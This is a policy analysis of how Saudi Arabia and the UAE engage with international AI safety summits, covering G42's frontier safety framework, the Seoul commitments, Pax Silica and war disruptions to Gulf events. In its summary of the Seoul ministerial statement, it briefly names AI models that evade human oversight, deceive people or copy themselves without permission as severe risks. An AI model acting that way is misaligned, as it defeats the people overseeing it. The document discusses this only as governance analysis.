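The people advising the Swiss have mostly pushed in the same direction. At the Global Network Initiative's workshop, which the Swiss communications office co-hosted, groups from five regions put human rights first. They wanted the summit to cover biometric surveillance, the taking of data without consent, and data centres' use of energy and water, as well as frontier risks. In *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI*, Digital Watch hopes that Geneva will move the conversation on from "polarised debates about doom or blind acceleration". Two Swiss ambassadors helped moderate an invitation-only round table in April 2026. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace drew on it for *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026),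 a paper for a government consultation meeting in Bern.

The agenda is still open, though. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications describes the framework as deliberately flexible because the field changes quickly, and is inviting governments, companies and researchers to hold preparatory events under the name "Road to Geneva". The Swiss planned to start work on the programme with the working groups in September 2026. If one of those groups takes on the testing of advanced models, frontier safety will be a substantial part of the Geneva agenda. The UAE could ask for such a group or offer to help run it, whether or not it is a co-chair.

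### What would a serious 2028 summit look like?

The UAE does not appear to have announced a date, city or theme for 2028, but it has published a list of aims. According to Middle East AI News, Al Olama and the government want to strengthen ties between countries, develop joint policies on responsible use, speed up adoption and help developing countries build capacity. The announcement also refers to "safe, reliable and ethical use of AI", but it does not mention dangerous capabilities, testing before release or loss of control. Such announcements are usually vague, so this one is weak evidence of what the UAE will do, but it fits Al Olama's preference for regulating uses of AI.

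Abu Dhabi's existing large AI events suggest what it might do by default. *AI race enters a new phase* (Rasheed, 2026) describes AI Everything Abu Dhabi, held in October 2026, as a summit about using AI in healthcare, energy and public services. The Abu Dhabi Global AI Summit is closer to a policy meeting. Its three priorities, according to Zawya's *AI access and governance take center stage*, are infrastructure, skills and responsible use, which includes safety and transparency. Its advertised participants included the head of G42, the president of Microsoft and the political scientist Ian Bremmer. A bigger version of either event would be easy to organise and would please nearly everyone who came.

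If the UAE holds its summit in the first half of 2028, it will have to make most of the decisions below well before the summit opens, and outsiders will be able to see nearly all of them.

| Decision | Sign of a summit on frontier safety | Sign of a trade fair |
|---|---|---|
| Working groups | One on testing the most capable models, co-chaired with a country that has a safety institute | Groups on adoption, investment and skills only |
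| Invitations to companies | The people who run safety tests and can delay a release | Chief executives and sales teams |
| Invitations to governments | Safety institutes, with both the US and China present | Ministers of investment and trade |
| The Seoul commitments | Each company reports in public on what it promised in 2024 | No mention of them |
| The declaration | At least one promise with a name and a date | General support for safe and trustworthy AI |
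| Emirati developers | G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute report first | They have the largest stands |
| After the summit | A public list of promises that passes to the next host | A total for the deals signed |

The Seoul commitments would be the most telling test. Companies have already made them, so the UAE would not have to negotiate a new text. It would have to write to each company in, say, autumn 2027 and ask which dangerous capabilities it had tested for, what limits it had set, and whether any model had crossed them. Then it would publish the answers and the names of the companies that did not reply. A few American and Chinese companies might well refuse. But the two Emirati signatories could hardly refuse their own government, and their answers would make it more awkward for the others to stay silent.

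It would also be difficult for the UAE, which is why it would be good evidence. The host would have to put uncomfortable questions to companies that it wants as investors and suppliers, and expose its own developers to the same questions. A panel with "safety" in its title is easy to arrange. A long list of signatories does not prove much either, as New Delhi showed, and famous chief executives could attend either kind of summit.

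The working groups would give the earliest sign. Switzerland planned to start its groups about nine months before the Geneva summit. If the UAE follows a similar timetable, its choices would be visible in the second half of 2027. If none of its groups deals with advanced models by then, a breakthrough on them at the summit is very unlikely.

A host can hold both kinds of summit at the same venue. India ran a start-up showcase alongside its meetings of ministers, and companies may be more willing to send senior people if they can also do business. But the commercial side could distract the host's officials, who have limited time to prepare.

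### Have the summits lost weight?

Many people who follow the series think its best days are over. The first summit brought a few dozen governments together over a specific danger, and the fourth produced a declaration so mild that 86 could support it. The UN has since started its own dialogue, with a firmer mandate and wider membership. At the Global Network Initiative's workshop, Latin American participants complained that the growing number of overlapping meetings, or "summit proliferation", was itself a problem. Participants from Asia asked whether anyone in Geneva would check what had happened to the promises made in New Delhi. Even the promoters sound impatient. Point Zero Forum's *From Bletchley to Geneva*, an advertisement for a conference panel, presents the 2027 summit as the moment when declarations "finally become durable governance frameworks".

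UVEK and EDA argued the opposite. They pointed out that UNESCO, the OECD and others had been working on AI for years, but that the summits were the first to bring the subject to the highest political level. They expected the summits to become more important as tension between the great powers grew. The two ministries were asking for money at the time, so they had good reason to be optimistic. Rivalry does make governments more anxious to meet, but it also makes it harder for them to agree.

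A better reply is that the summit series, unlike the UN, has persuaded competing developers from the United States, China, Europe and the Gulf to sign the same specific promises about dangerous models, which they did in Seoul. The UN Dialogue has to accommodate any member state that attends, whereas a summit host can pick, say, twenty companies and three governments and spend a year on one question. No host since Seoul has used that freedom for frontier safety, but a future host still could. Hosting has therefore lost less of its influence than the declarations have.

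Geneva could change this before the UAE's turn comes. The Global Network Initiative reports that Swiss officials are considering how to make the summit series more permanent and carry its work over from one summit to the next. Participants at the workshop proposed a public register with a named owner and timetable for every commitment, reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. If the Swiss set up something like this, the UAE would have less freedom than France or India had, because it would inherit a list of promises to follow up and would have to explain publicly why it had dropped any of them.

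## What have the two states signed and said about frontier AI safety?

Saudi Arabia and the UAE have both signed texts that go much further on frontier AI than anything their ministers say in speeches. They signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Six months later in Seoul, they joined a ministerial statement that covers biological weapons and AI systems that evade human oversight. The UAE may well be asked about its own commitments if it uses its 2028 summit to ask companies whether they kept theirs.

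### Who signed what

Saudi Arabia and the UAE have both endorsed three of the four main AI summit texts. Saudi Arabia did not sign the fourth, from Paris, though the UAE did, according to the list in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), issued on the summit's last day. Both states are listed in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Both also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, whose list of endorsers, published by the AI Impact Summit (2026), has grown from the 86 countries first reported to 90, plus the European Union and a UN fund for agriculture.

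| Text or body | Saudi Arabia | UAE | What it asks of a government on severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Help identify frontier risks; build national policies, including tools for safety testing |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Help define which capabilities pose severe risks; promote outside evaluation of dangerous models developed at home |
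| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | Yes | Nothing new; it notes the voluntary commitments from earlier summits |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Nothing specific; it supports voluntary, industry-led measures on security |
| Network of AI safety institutes | No | No | Work with other members on testing advanced models |

Saudi Arabia's absence from the Paris signatories is puzzling, because Alghamdi, the head of SDAIA, spoke at the summit. Safety is very unlikely to have been the obstacle. The only paragraph on it in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) praises two earlier summits whose texts Saudi Arabia had already signed. Riyadh may have disliked the references to human rights and gender equality, although the UAE accepted them, or preferred not to sign something that the new American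 administration had just refused. It may also have been late, since the Élysée said that more countries might still sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). The statement contains no obligations on frontier AI, so Saudi Arabia did not avoid any by not signing.

Their absence from the network of safety institutes matters more. It dates from the leaders' session in Seoul, which was much smaller than the ministers' meeting. Ten countries and the European Union, but neither Gulf state, agreed there to cooperate on the science of AI safety, as the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) records. The same eleven parties issued the leaders' declaration, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

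Kenya was not one of the eleven in 2024 but has since joined the network, so a country can join without having been present then or having a large AI industry. Saudi Arabia and the UAE may never have been invited, and it is unclear whether either has ever asked to join.

### What they promised in Seoul

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration recognised that frontier models could cause harm through misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop domestic policies. The declaration leaves each country wide discretion, since it calls for collaboration "as appropriate" and accepts that approaches may differ with "national circumstances".

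The Seoul ministerial statement is the strongest text on frontier AI that either government has signed. It gives two examples of what would count as a severe risk:

- A model could meaningfully help people outside any government to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, by manipulating or deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without permission.

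Ministers then agreed to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They recognised that governments had a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluations of potentially dangerous models developed in their countries. They also planned to share good practice and test data through their AI safety institutes or "other relevant institutions", which allows for countries without an institute.

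China signed at Bletchley but is not among the 27 countries in the Seoul statement, so both Gulf states went further than China on this one text.

Little seems to have come of the work on thresholds. The Paris statement does not mention them, and the New Delhi declaration does not contain the word "safety". This is a collective failure, and it would be unfair to blame two of the 27 governments for it, but it affects how their signatures should be read. Saudi Arabia and the UAE endorsed a text about AI systems that copy themselves without permission, and 21 months later they, like most of the other signatories, endorsed one about "industry-led voluntary measures".

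Both governments followed up on Bletchley in one small way, by each naming an expert to the panel that advises on the International AI Safety Report. The nominees for the first full edition, in January 2025, were Fahad Albalawi of Saudi Arabia's SDAIA and Marwan Alserkal of the UAE's Ministry of Cabinet Affairs. Panel members comment on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide what goes in the report. It is unclear whether both states kept a nominee for the second edition, in February 2026.

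### The two Emirati companies

Unlike Saudi Arabia, the UAE has developers that made promises of their own. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) signed the Seoul commitments (Stickings, 2024, *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge*). The UK government singled out TII and the Chinese developer Zhipu in its press release, apparently to show how far the pledge reached beyond the usual American companies.

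The full text, archived online in AGORA's collection of AI policies as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also gives governments a role. Companies should set their risk thresholds with input from trusted outsiders, including their "home governments as appropriate", and share with them the details that are too sensitive to publish. The commitments therefore already give the UAE government a basis to question G42 and TII about dangerous capabilities, without a new law or a summit. Neither the government nor the companies seem to have reported any such exchange.

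The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a developer that trails the leaders can argue that they don't apply to its models. The promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit is harder to avoid, because every signatory made it.

G42 kept that promise, but TII apparently did not. METR, an American non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, listed twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and mentioned similar documents from IBM and Samsung. TII appears in neither group. A later edition under the same title lists the same twelve companies.

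TII's Falcon models are probably well behind the frontier, and TII may think they are too far behind to need a framework. But it has released Falcon models for anyone to download, and because it can't recall them, it has more reason than most developers to decide beforehand what it would refuse to release.

### How G42's framework works

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework in early February 2025, days before the Paris summit. METR and SaferAI, a French risk-management non-profit, helped write it. G42 tests its models throughout their development and use, and applies stronger safeguards if a model crosses a threshold.

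The framework covers two kinds of capability, which METR quotes:

- The biological threshold is a model that enables somebody with only introductory biology to develop a biological weapon, for instance through detailed advice or by automating parts of the work. A model that helps design new and substantially more damaging weapons would also cross it.
- The cyber threshold is a model that automates powerful attacks "in a way that could cause critical damage".

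An evaluator could test the first part of the biological threshold fairly directly, by giving beginners harmless tasks that need similar skills and comparing those who have the model with those who don't. The cyber threshold is much vaguer, because people could reasonably disagree about what counts as powerful or critical. Magic, an American coding company, was more exact in its own policy, where one trigger is a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find previously unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure.

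G42's framework does not cover loss of control. The company's website lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions", although its press release said the framework also introduced clear thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks". METR's comparison of twelve policies supports the website's account. Eight of them covered loss of control, autonomous models or AI that automates AI research, but G42's did not. Nine months before G42 announced the framework, the UAE's minister had joined a statement that named evading human oversight as a severe risk.

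As a model becomes more dangerous, two kinds of safeguards become stricter. One limits what users can do with the model, and the other protects its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them has the model.

| Level | Safeguards on use | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | No significant security risk, so G42 could release the model openly |
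| 2 | Live monitoring, filters on prompts, detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls and simulated attacks |
| 3 | Adversarial testing and release in stages | Encryption, access that needs more than one person's approval, checks on every user and device |
| 4 | "Maximum safety protocols" | "Maximum security measures" |

G42's summary gives almost no detail about the fourth level, the one that would matter in a catastrophe. Such policies often have this weakness because developers find it difficult to specify safeguards for models that nobody has built.

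G42's Frontier AI Governance Board oversees compliance and handles incidents. Andrew Jackson, the company's chief responsible AI officer, leads it, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework* (2025). The other members G42 named are its head of technology risk, general counsel and head of responsible AI, so all four work for the company. G42 promised internal audits and a yearly external review, which would let outsiders examine the board's decisions but not vote on them.

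### Is the framework any good?

As written, G42's safety policy compares surprisingly well with those of other companies. METR checked the policies for nine elements, including thresholds, protection of model weights, and conditions for halting a model's release or development. Only the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and G42 had all nine.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and G42 came third.

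| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Median of the twelve | 18% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 54% |

The study comes from SaferAI, which helped G42 write the framework, as its researchers disclose in a footnote. Even if it marks honestly, an adviser will tend to recommend the things that it later gives marks for. The scores also cover only written commitments, so a company could score well with a policy it doesn't follow, while good practices would score badly if they were thinly documented.

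G42 scored 90% for matching each danger threshold with a described level of security, the highest of any company, but zero for quantifying that security. Its 38% on governance was second only to Anthropic's score. It got 10% for numerical danger thresholds, which is poor but not unusual, since no company got more than 25%. An outsider would therefore have a hard time proving that G42 had crossed one of its own thresholds.

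G42's actions under the framework are less clear. It introduced an "X-Risks Leaderboard" that measures models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, according to Fast Company Middle East. The leaderboard is useful and is more than many signatories have offered, but it does not show whether G42's board has ever delayed or restricted one of the company's own models.

G42 also planned to implement the framework in three phases, the last starting after twelve months, and promised an annual transparency report. By that timetable the first report should have appeared by early 2026, but the company's web page on the framework offers only the framework itself for download. There is also no clear sign of a revision. METR's later list gives new version numbers for the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies but not for G42's, which is weak evidence that G42 had not revised it.

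### Is there a Saudi equivalent?

Humain, the Saudi state-owned AI company, appears not to have joined the safety commitments that 16 AI developers signed in Seoul. It did not exist at the time, as the kingdom launched it only in May 2025. It could have joined later, as four other companies had done by March 2025, according to METR. It is not among the companies with a safety policy in either edition of METR's list, or among the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

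Timing is less of an excuse for SDAIA, which had developed an Arabic language model, ALLaM, by May 2024. TII's signature also shows that a government research body could take part. SDAIA has national ethics principles, but a developer could follow all of them without deciding which capabilities should stop it from releasing a model.

This gap probably poses little practical danger for now, because no Saudi model is close to the frontier. The danger would grow if Humain began training much larger models or releasing capable ones openly.

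### What the ministers talk about

Alghamdi gave a good example of the Saudi position in February 2025, when he spoke in front of President Macron at an AI summit in Paris. According to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads AI governance on global stage* (2025), he argued that governments, companies, civil society and under-represented communities should all help shape AI. He said that without a range of views, AI could worsen inequality, reinforce bias and favour certain groups. He also said that the kingdom had published 65 AI policies on the OECD's policy observatory, behind only the United States and Britain.

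That last figure deserves some scepticism, because national contact points supply the database's entries and a high count partly reflects diligent filing. An entry may also describe a training centre rather than a law. Most of the rest of the speech listed things that Saudi Arabia had hosted or founded. The reported parts do not mention dangerous capabilities, which a Saudi minister had agreed to help define nine months earlier.

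The New Delhi summit in February 2026 produced even less on frontier AI safety. Middle East AI News reported that Al Olama, the Emirati AI minister, said the future of AI depends on dialogue between governments, institutions and decision-makers. Saudi Arabia's main business there was the capacity-building network it proposed with Kenya.

Taken together with statements elsewhere, the two countries' messages look like this:

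| Subject | Saudi Arabia | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Access | AI should serve everyone and governments should treat it as a necessity | Many people should have the technology, and poorer countries need help to build capacity |
| Ethics | Bias, inequality, Islamic values | Responsible and ethical use |
| Sovereignty | Countries should adapt common principles to their own priorities and cultures | AI should develop in its national or regional context |
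| Misuse | Forgery by generative AI | Hate speech and false information |
| Loss of control | Nothing prominent | Al Olama's warning at the UN about "tyrannical" technology, without a proposed test or limit |

Both states focus most on access to AI. Soon after the Bletchley summit, Soliman saw a difference in style, with Saudi Arabia presenting the views of non-Western members in the G20 and the UAE championing the technology industry. By 2026 the two states sounded much more alike.

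The row on misuse shows most clearly how the two states' speeches differ from what they have signed. Both have signed a text about biological weapons, but their ministers rarely mention the subject. Forged videos and online hatred are real problems, but a government can discuss them without questioning whether anyone should build or release a particular model.

This pattern had changed little by late 2026. Neither government has prominently stated a position on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) or on pausing frontier model development.

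### Institutions and rules at home

Neither state appears to have an AI safety institute. SDAIA and the Emirati AI minister's office both make AI policy, but their main job is to get more people to use AI. Abu Dhabi could set up a safety institute more easily than Saudi Arabia, because TII and MBZUAI, the AI university, already employ researchers who could test advanced models.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE also seem to have no binding rules aimed specifically at developers of frontier models. By contrast, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for those that violate their own, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. If G42 ignored its framework in Abu Dhabi, it would probably face only reputational damage.

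Saudi Arabia has done slightly more on incidents. Alghamdi told the Paris summit that the kingdom had launched an Arabic-language observatory of AI policies and incidents for the Middle East. This could fill a gap, since people who track AI failures rely heavily on reports in English. But an observatory collects what others disclose. Alghamdi did not describe any duty on companies to report accidents or near misses, and newspapers would not hear about near misses with unreleased models.

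### Cautious support, or signatures that cost nothing?

On a favourable reading, the two governments chose to take part when they could easily have stayed away. They went to Bletchley when some of the summit's critics were calling catastrophic risk a distraction, and they signed in Seoul when China did not. An Emirati company then wrote a safety framework with two demanding outside advisers, and it compares well with those of much larger American firms. On this view, the ministers talk about access because people at home and in poorer countries care about it, and they leave the technical work to others.

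However, these commitments required almost nothing of either state. The Seoul promise about outside evaluations covers models developed in a signatory's own jurisdiction, and neither country was developing the leading ones. The sequence of signatures is also a reason to doubt that either government cared strongly about frontier safety. Both signed a text on catastrophic risk when the hosts wanted one, and later one on development when India did. Governments that did care strongly might have complained when frontier safety disappeared from the texts, as Britain did in Paris, but no such complaint from Riyadh or Abu Dhabi is on record.

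G42's framework is the best evidence for the favourable reading, but it also has a commercial explanation. The company has Microsoft as an investor and depends on American chips, so it needs to convince Washington that nobody will steal or divert the advanced technology it holds. The framework scored highest on protecting model weights. A commercial motive doesn't make the safeguards less real, but it suggests that G42 would be slower to spend money on risks its American partners don't ask about, such as loss of control.

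The second reading fits the record better so far, though its main premise is weaker than it looks. In the Seoul statement, ministers also recognised a role in managing the risks from the *use* of frontier models in their countries. That applies even to a government that buys its models abroad, and especially to the UAE, which wants AI agents in half of its government operations within two years. Large data centres are also under construction in both countries, and if an American company trained a frontier model in one of them, the host government could no longer say that such models are developed elsewhere.

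An easy way to test the two readings is to see whether the government of Abu Dhabi has TII, which it owns, publish a safety framework well before the 2028 summit. TII promised in May 2024 to publish one by February 2025. The government could tell it to do so now, and to cover loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

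## How do the rivalry and the regional war affect who can convene?

In 2026, war disrupted meetings in the Gulf far more than the rivalry between Saudi Arabia and the UAE did. Organisers moved or cancelled many Emirati events in the spring because of Iranian strikes, and Saudi ones in October because of strikes by the Houthis, an Iran-aligned movement in Yemen. The Saudi and Emirati governments quarrelled in public early in the year, but there is little direct evidence that they compete to host talks on rules for AI.

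### Is there a contest over venues?

Saudi Arabia and the UAE certainly compete over data centres and capital. *Saudi Arabia, UAE competing in artificial intelligence* (Salvi, 2025) describes a "two horse race" in which both states are investing billions and courting the same American technology companies. According to the magazine Diplomatic Courier, officials often play down the AI rivalry in public, so their silence about venues is little evidence that the two states aren't competing over those too.

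The public record on AI governance contains almost no other evidence of a contest over venues, such as both states bidding for the same meeting, scheduling their summits against each other, or keeping their ministers away from the neighbour's events.

Nobody has reported a Saudi bid for the AI summit series or an Emirati bid for UNESCO's ethics forum. The Swiss government's papers did not name the other countries that wanted the 2027 summit, so a Saudi bid is possible. The two countries' 2026 events did not clash either. The UNESCO forum in Riyadh ran until 17 September, and AI Everything Abu Dhabi was due on 6 and 7 October, according to Rasheed.

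Officials have said very little about the rivalry. The closest any came to boasting at the other country's expense was in June 2026, when Saeed Al Hajeri, an Emirati minister of state, said he was proud that the UAE was "among the first in the Gulf" to join Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, Gulf News reported. He did not mention that Saudi Arabia had not joined.

The rivalry over events is clearer in finance. Oninvest (2026), an investment news site, described Dubai Future Finance Week as the emirate's response to conferences such as the Future Investment Initiative (FII), a large annual gathering of financiers in Riyadh. If so, Dubai could also respond to a successful Saudi conference in another field, but nobody seems to have described an AI governance event this way.

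UAE companies have stayed away from a Saudi event at least once. Semafor (2026) reported that about 30 were listed as exhibitors at the World Defense Show in Riyadh in February 2026, but none turned up. The space for EDGE, one of Abu Dhabi's biggest arms makers, became a coffee shop. Breaking Defense (2026) did find some products from firms with Emirati ties, generally shown through parent or sister companies. Two sources had told Reuters before the show that firms were pulling out (Maccioni, Osseiran and El Dahan, 2026). Analysts blamed the dispute between the two governments, which was sharpest over Yemen.

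This is decent evidence that bad relations can keep people away from events in Riyadh. But arms companies have much more to do with a dispute over Yemen than AI researchers do. Semafor also mentions in passing that some companies based in the UAE were having difficulty getting Saudi visas, which may be more worrying for AI meetings because people who can't enter the country can't attend.

The claim that Saudi Arabia and the UAE are competing over AI governance venues is therefore mostly an inference from two rich neighbours making similar efforts at the same time, though a reasonable one given what has happened in finance and defence.

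### Two neighbours, two sets of forums

Saudi Arabia has mostly worked with UNESCO and on ethics, while the UAE is due to host the 2028 summit and has closer ties with Washington. Each state seems to have taken the opportunities that came up, rather than deliberately dividing the field with the other. When the Saudi cabinet approved ICAIRE in July 2023, the AI summit series had not yet held its first meeting.

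Saudi Arabia's membership of the Global Partnership on AI is also an exception to the pattern, because it has nothing to do with UNESCO. The kingdom announced it on 21 February 2026, and SDAIA is leading the accession, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026). The UAE's state news agency announced the 2028 summit on the same day, so each government had an achievement to publicise.

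Both states also attend most of the important meetings elsewhere:

| Meeting | Saudi Arabia | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| World Governments Summit, Dubai, February 2025 | Economy and finance ministers | Host |
| World Economic Forum, Davos, January 2026 | Large delegation | Large delegation |
| World Defense Show, Riyadh, February 2026 | Host | About 30 firms listed, hardly any present |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | President of SDAIA | Crown prince of Abu Dhabi |
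| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | Communications minister, president of SDAIA | AI minister |
| UNESCO ethics forum, Riyadh, September 2026 | Host | Unclear |

Saudi Arabia and the UAE both sent delegations to Davos, though their dispute followed them there (Sergie, 2026, *Saudi-UAE rift hangs over Davos delegations*). The UAE sent a more senior representative than Saudi Arabia to the summit in New Delhi, according to *Gulf states head to India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Middle East AI News, 2026), as one would expect of a country about to become a host. In June 2026, four months after the empty stands in Riyadh, the UAE supported the statement on AI that Saudi Arabia made on behalf of the Arab Group at the United Nations.

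Attendance at each other's events is a better test, but the good evidence is old. According to the Saudi Press Agency's *Saudi Minister of Economy, Planning Participates in World Governments Summit* (2025), the Saudi economy minister, Faisal Alibrahim, told the summit in Dubai in February 2025 that Gulf integration was a "multiplier" and not a national compromise. His colleague at the finance ministry chaired a session of the Arab Fiscal Forum there, according to Ajel News' *Finance Minister Participates in World Governments Summit, 9th Arab Fiscal Forum* (2025).

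The Dubai Media Office's *UAE President and Mohammed bin Rashid welcome the UAE guests* (2026) reports the organisers' claim of more than 500 ministers and representatives of over 150 governments for the 2026 edition. It is unclear whether any of the ministers were Saudi, or whether the UAE sent anyone to the UNESCO forum in Riyadh. An Emirati minister on stage in Riyadh would have been good evidence that the dispute had not spread to AI governance.

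### Pax Silica

The two states' positions differ most clearly in Pax Silica. The United States invited eight countries, including the UAE, Israel, South Korea and Britain, to a meeting at the White House on 12 December 2025. Saudi Arabia was not invited, according to Semafor's *Global powers target Gulf AI collaborations* (2025), although it had agreed with Washington a month earlier to set up a rare earth refinery in the kingdom.

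The UAE joined Pax Silica on 14 January 2026, when Al Hajeri signed the declaration in Abu Dhabi with Jacob Helberg, an American under-secretary of state, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). It became the ninth member, after Qatar. Helberg had also held a first round of talks in Riyadh that week, according to Gulf News' *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains*. EnterpriseAM reported that discussions on bringing in Saudi Arabia were in their "early stages".

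They do not seem to have gone much further. In June 2026 Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE were the Gulf states that signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunities at the group's second summit, in Washington (Middle East AI News, *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, 2026). In November ten countries, including the UAE and Qatar but not Saudi Arabia, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology, according to the list of signatories in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026).

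(Middle East AI News calls all 35 countries behind the June statement members of Pax Silica. The Brookings briefing counted only 24 signatories that summer, so the larger number probably includes countries that endorsed the statement without joining the group.)

Saudi Arabia's absence is weak evidence that it and the UAE are competing over forums. Washington decided whom to invite, and there is no evidence that the UAE tried to keep Saudi Arabia out. Qatar and Bahrain were also involved, so the United States was not choosing a single Gulf partner. Neither Washington nor Riyadh seems to have explained why Saudi Arabia was absent. The absence does support the claim that the UAE is closer than Saudi Arabia to American technology policy.

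The UAE's participation in Pax Silica is also little evidence of its role as a host, because the United States convenes the group. Middle East AI News credits the UAE with helping to shape the group's rules before they were fixed, but the Emirati evidence for this is thin. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) praises the country's "trusted" role without naming a rule that it changed. The report that Gulf News carried from the UAE's state news agency repeats the ministry's text largely word for word.

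According to Middle East AI News, the UAE has made a more specific proposal for a platform that would let members verify where advanced American AI chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The UAE's motive is fairly obvious, since Emirati companies depend on those chips. The platform's purpose is export control, but governments would need much the same information to check compliance with a limit on training dangerous models. If the UAE built the platform and opened it to such checks, it would do more for frontier safety than most summit declarations.

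Membership in Pax Silica could make it harder for the UAE to bring China to the 2028 summit, because the United States set up the group partly to reduce Chinese influence over chips and minerals. The risk is probably modest, since India was already expected to join when it hosted the New Delhi summit, and China still endorsed the declaration there. But Chinese officials might object more strongly if the UAE put the group's export controls on the summit's agenda.

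### What the war did to the calendar

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. By 7 April organisers had rescheduled 269 events across the Gulf, and the UAE was worst affected, with 17 cancellations and 50 postponements, according to figures from the consultancy Northbourne Advisory in Skift's *Gulf Events Market Splits. Regional Attendees Push On, Western Delegates Pull Back* (2026). The UAE also had more to lose, since its conference and exhibition business was worth about $6 billion in 2025, nearly twice Saudi Arabia's.

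Saudi Arabia was hit less often at first but still lost an important meeting. The World Economic Forum had planned to hold its Global Collaboration and Growth Meeting in Jeddah on 22 and 23 April, but postponed it a month beforehand. The Saudi Ministry of Economy and Planning's *World Economic Forum announces the rescheduling* (2026) stresses that the consultations took place "at the Forum's request" and that the kingdom remained "fully equipped" to host. Both statements may well be true, but even a well-equipped host loses a meeting if the organisation that owns it decides not to come.

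The position had reversed by the autumn. Dubai expected more than 100 shows in the last four months of the year (Albarakati, 2026, *Dubai crams events delayed by the war into autumn*). The Arabian Travel Market opened there in September after moving twice, and the technology fair GITEX was due to attract 200,000 visitors in December. These exhibitions were also meant to show that the city was safe, according to *Dubai gears up for busy event season with packed year-end calendar* (Talwar Badam, 2026).

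The Houthis then attacked targets in Saudi Arabia, including the headquarters of the state oil company and Riyadh's international airport, where at least 18 people died, according to Azhari, Maccioni and colleagues (2026), in *Saudi Arabia postpones its 'Davos in the Desert' conference after attacks*. On 19 October, a week before the FII was due to open, its organisers postponed it. The heads of Goldman Sachs and Citi had been on the draft programme. The FII is now scheduled for October 2027, according to Essaid (2026), in *Saudi Arabia sets October 2027 date for next iteration of flagship FII*. Organisers also cancelled or postponed sports, entertainment and cultural events, according to Al-Monitor's *From Six Kings Slam to FIFAe finals, Saudi Arabia's events derailed* (2026).

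Four days after the FII's announcement, Arab News' *Saudi Arabia postpones UN World Data Forum and Saudi Statistics Forum* (2026) reported that the UN meeting, due in Riyadh in November, had also been postponed until 2027. The Saudi statistics authority said it wanted a better experience for participants and wide international attendance, but the underlying problem was the difficulty of bringing thousands of foreigners to a city whose airport had just come under attack.

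| Event | City | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum meeting | Jeddah | April 2026 | To be announced |
| Capital Markets Forum | Riyadh | April 2026 | 2027 |
| AIM Congress, on investment | Dubai | April 2026 | September 2026 |
| TOKEN2049, on cryptocurrency | Dubai | April 2026 | April 2027 |
| Arabian Travel Market | Dubai | May 2026 | August, then September 2026 |
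| Dubai Future Finance Week | Dubai | Spring 2026 | November 2026 |
| Future Investment Initiative | Riyadh | October 2026 | October 2027 |
| UN World Data Forum | Riyadh | November 2026 | 2027 |

The table makes the UAE look more resilient than it may be. Most of the Emirati events moved by a few months and most of the Saudi ones by about a year, but the UAE was luckier in its timing. An organiser who loses a date in April can still use the autumn, which isn't possible after losing one in late October. Abu Dhabi had AI Everything scheduled for early October and the energy conference Adipec for November, and no Emirati postponement that autumn seems comparable to the loss of the FII.

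The UNESCO forum was also lucky in its timing. It met in Riyadh in mid-September, after the worst of the spring fighting and a few weeks before the strikes on the capital. A month later, it would probably have been moved too. SDAIA's own GAIN Summit had been due the same week but had already been postponed to September 2027. The official reason was to allow more consultation on the programme, so it is not established that the war caused the delay.

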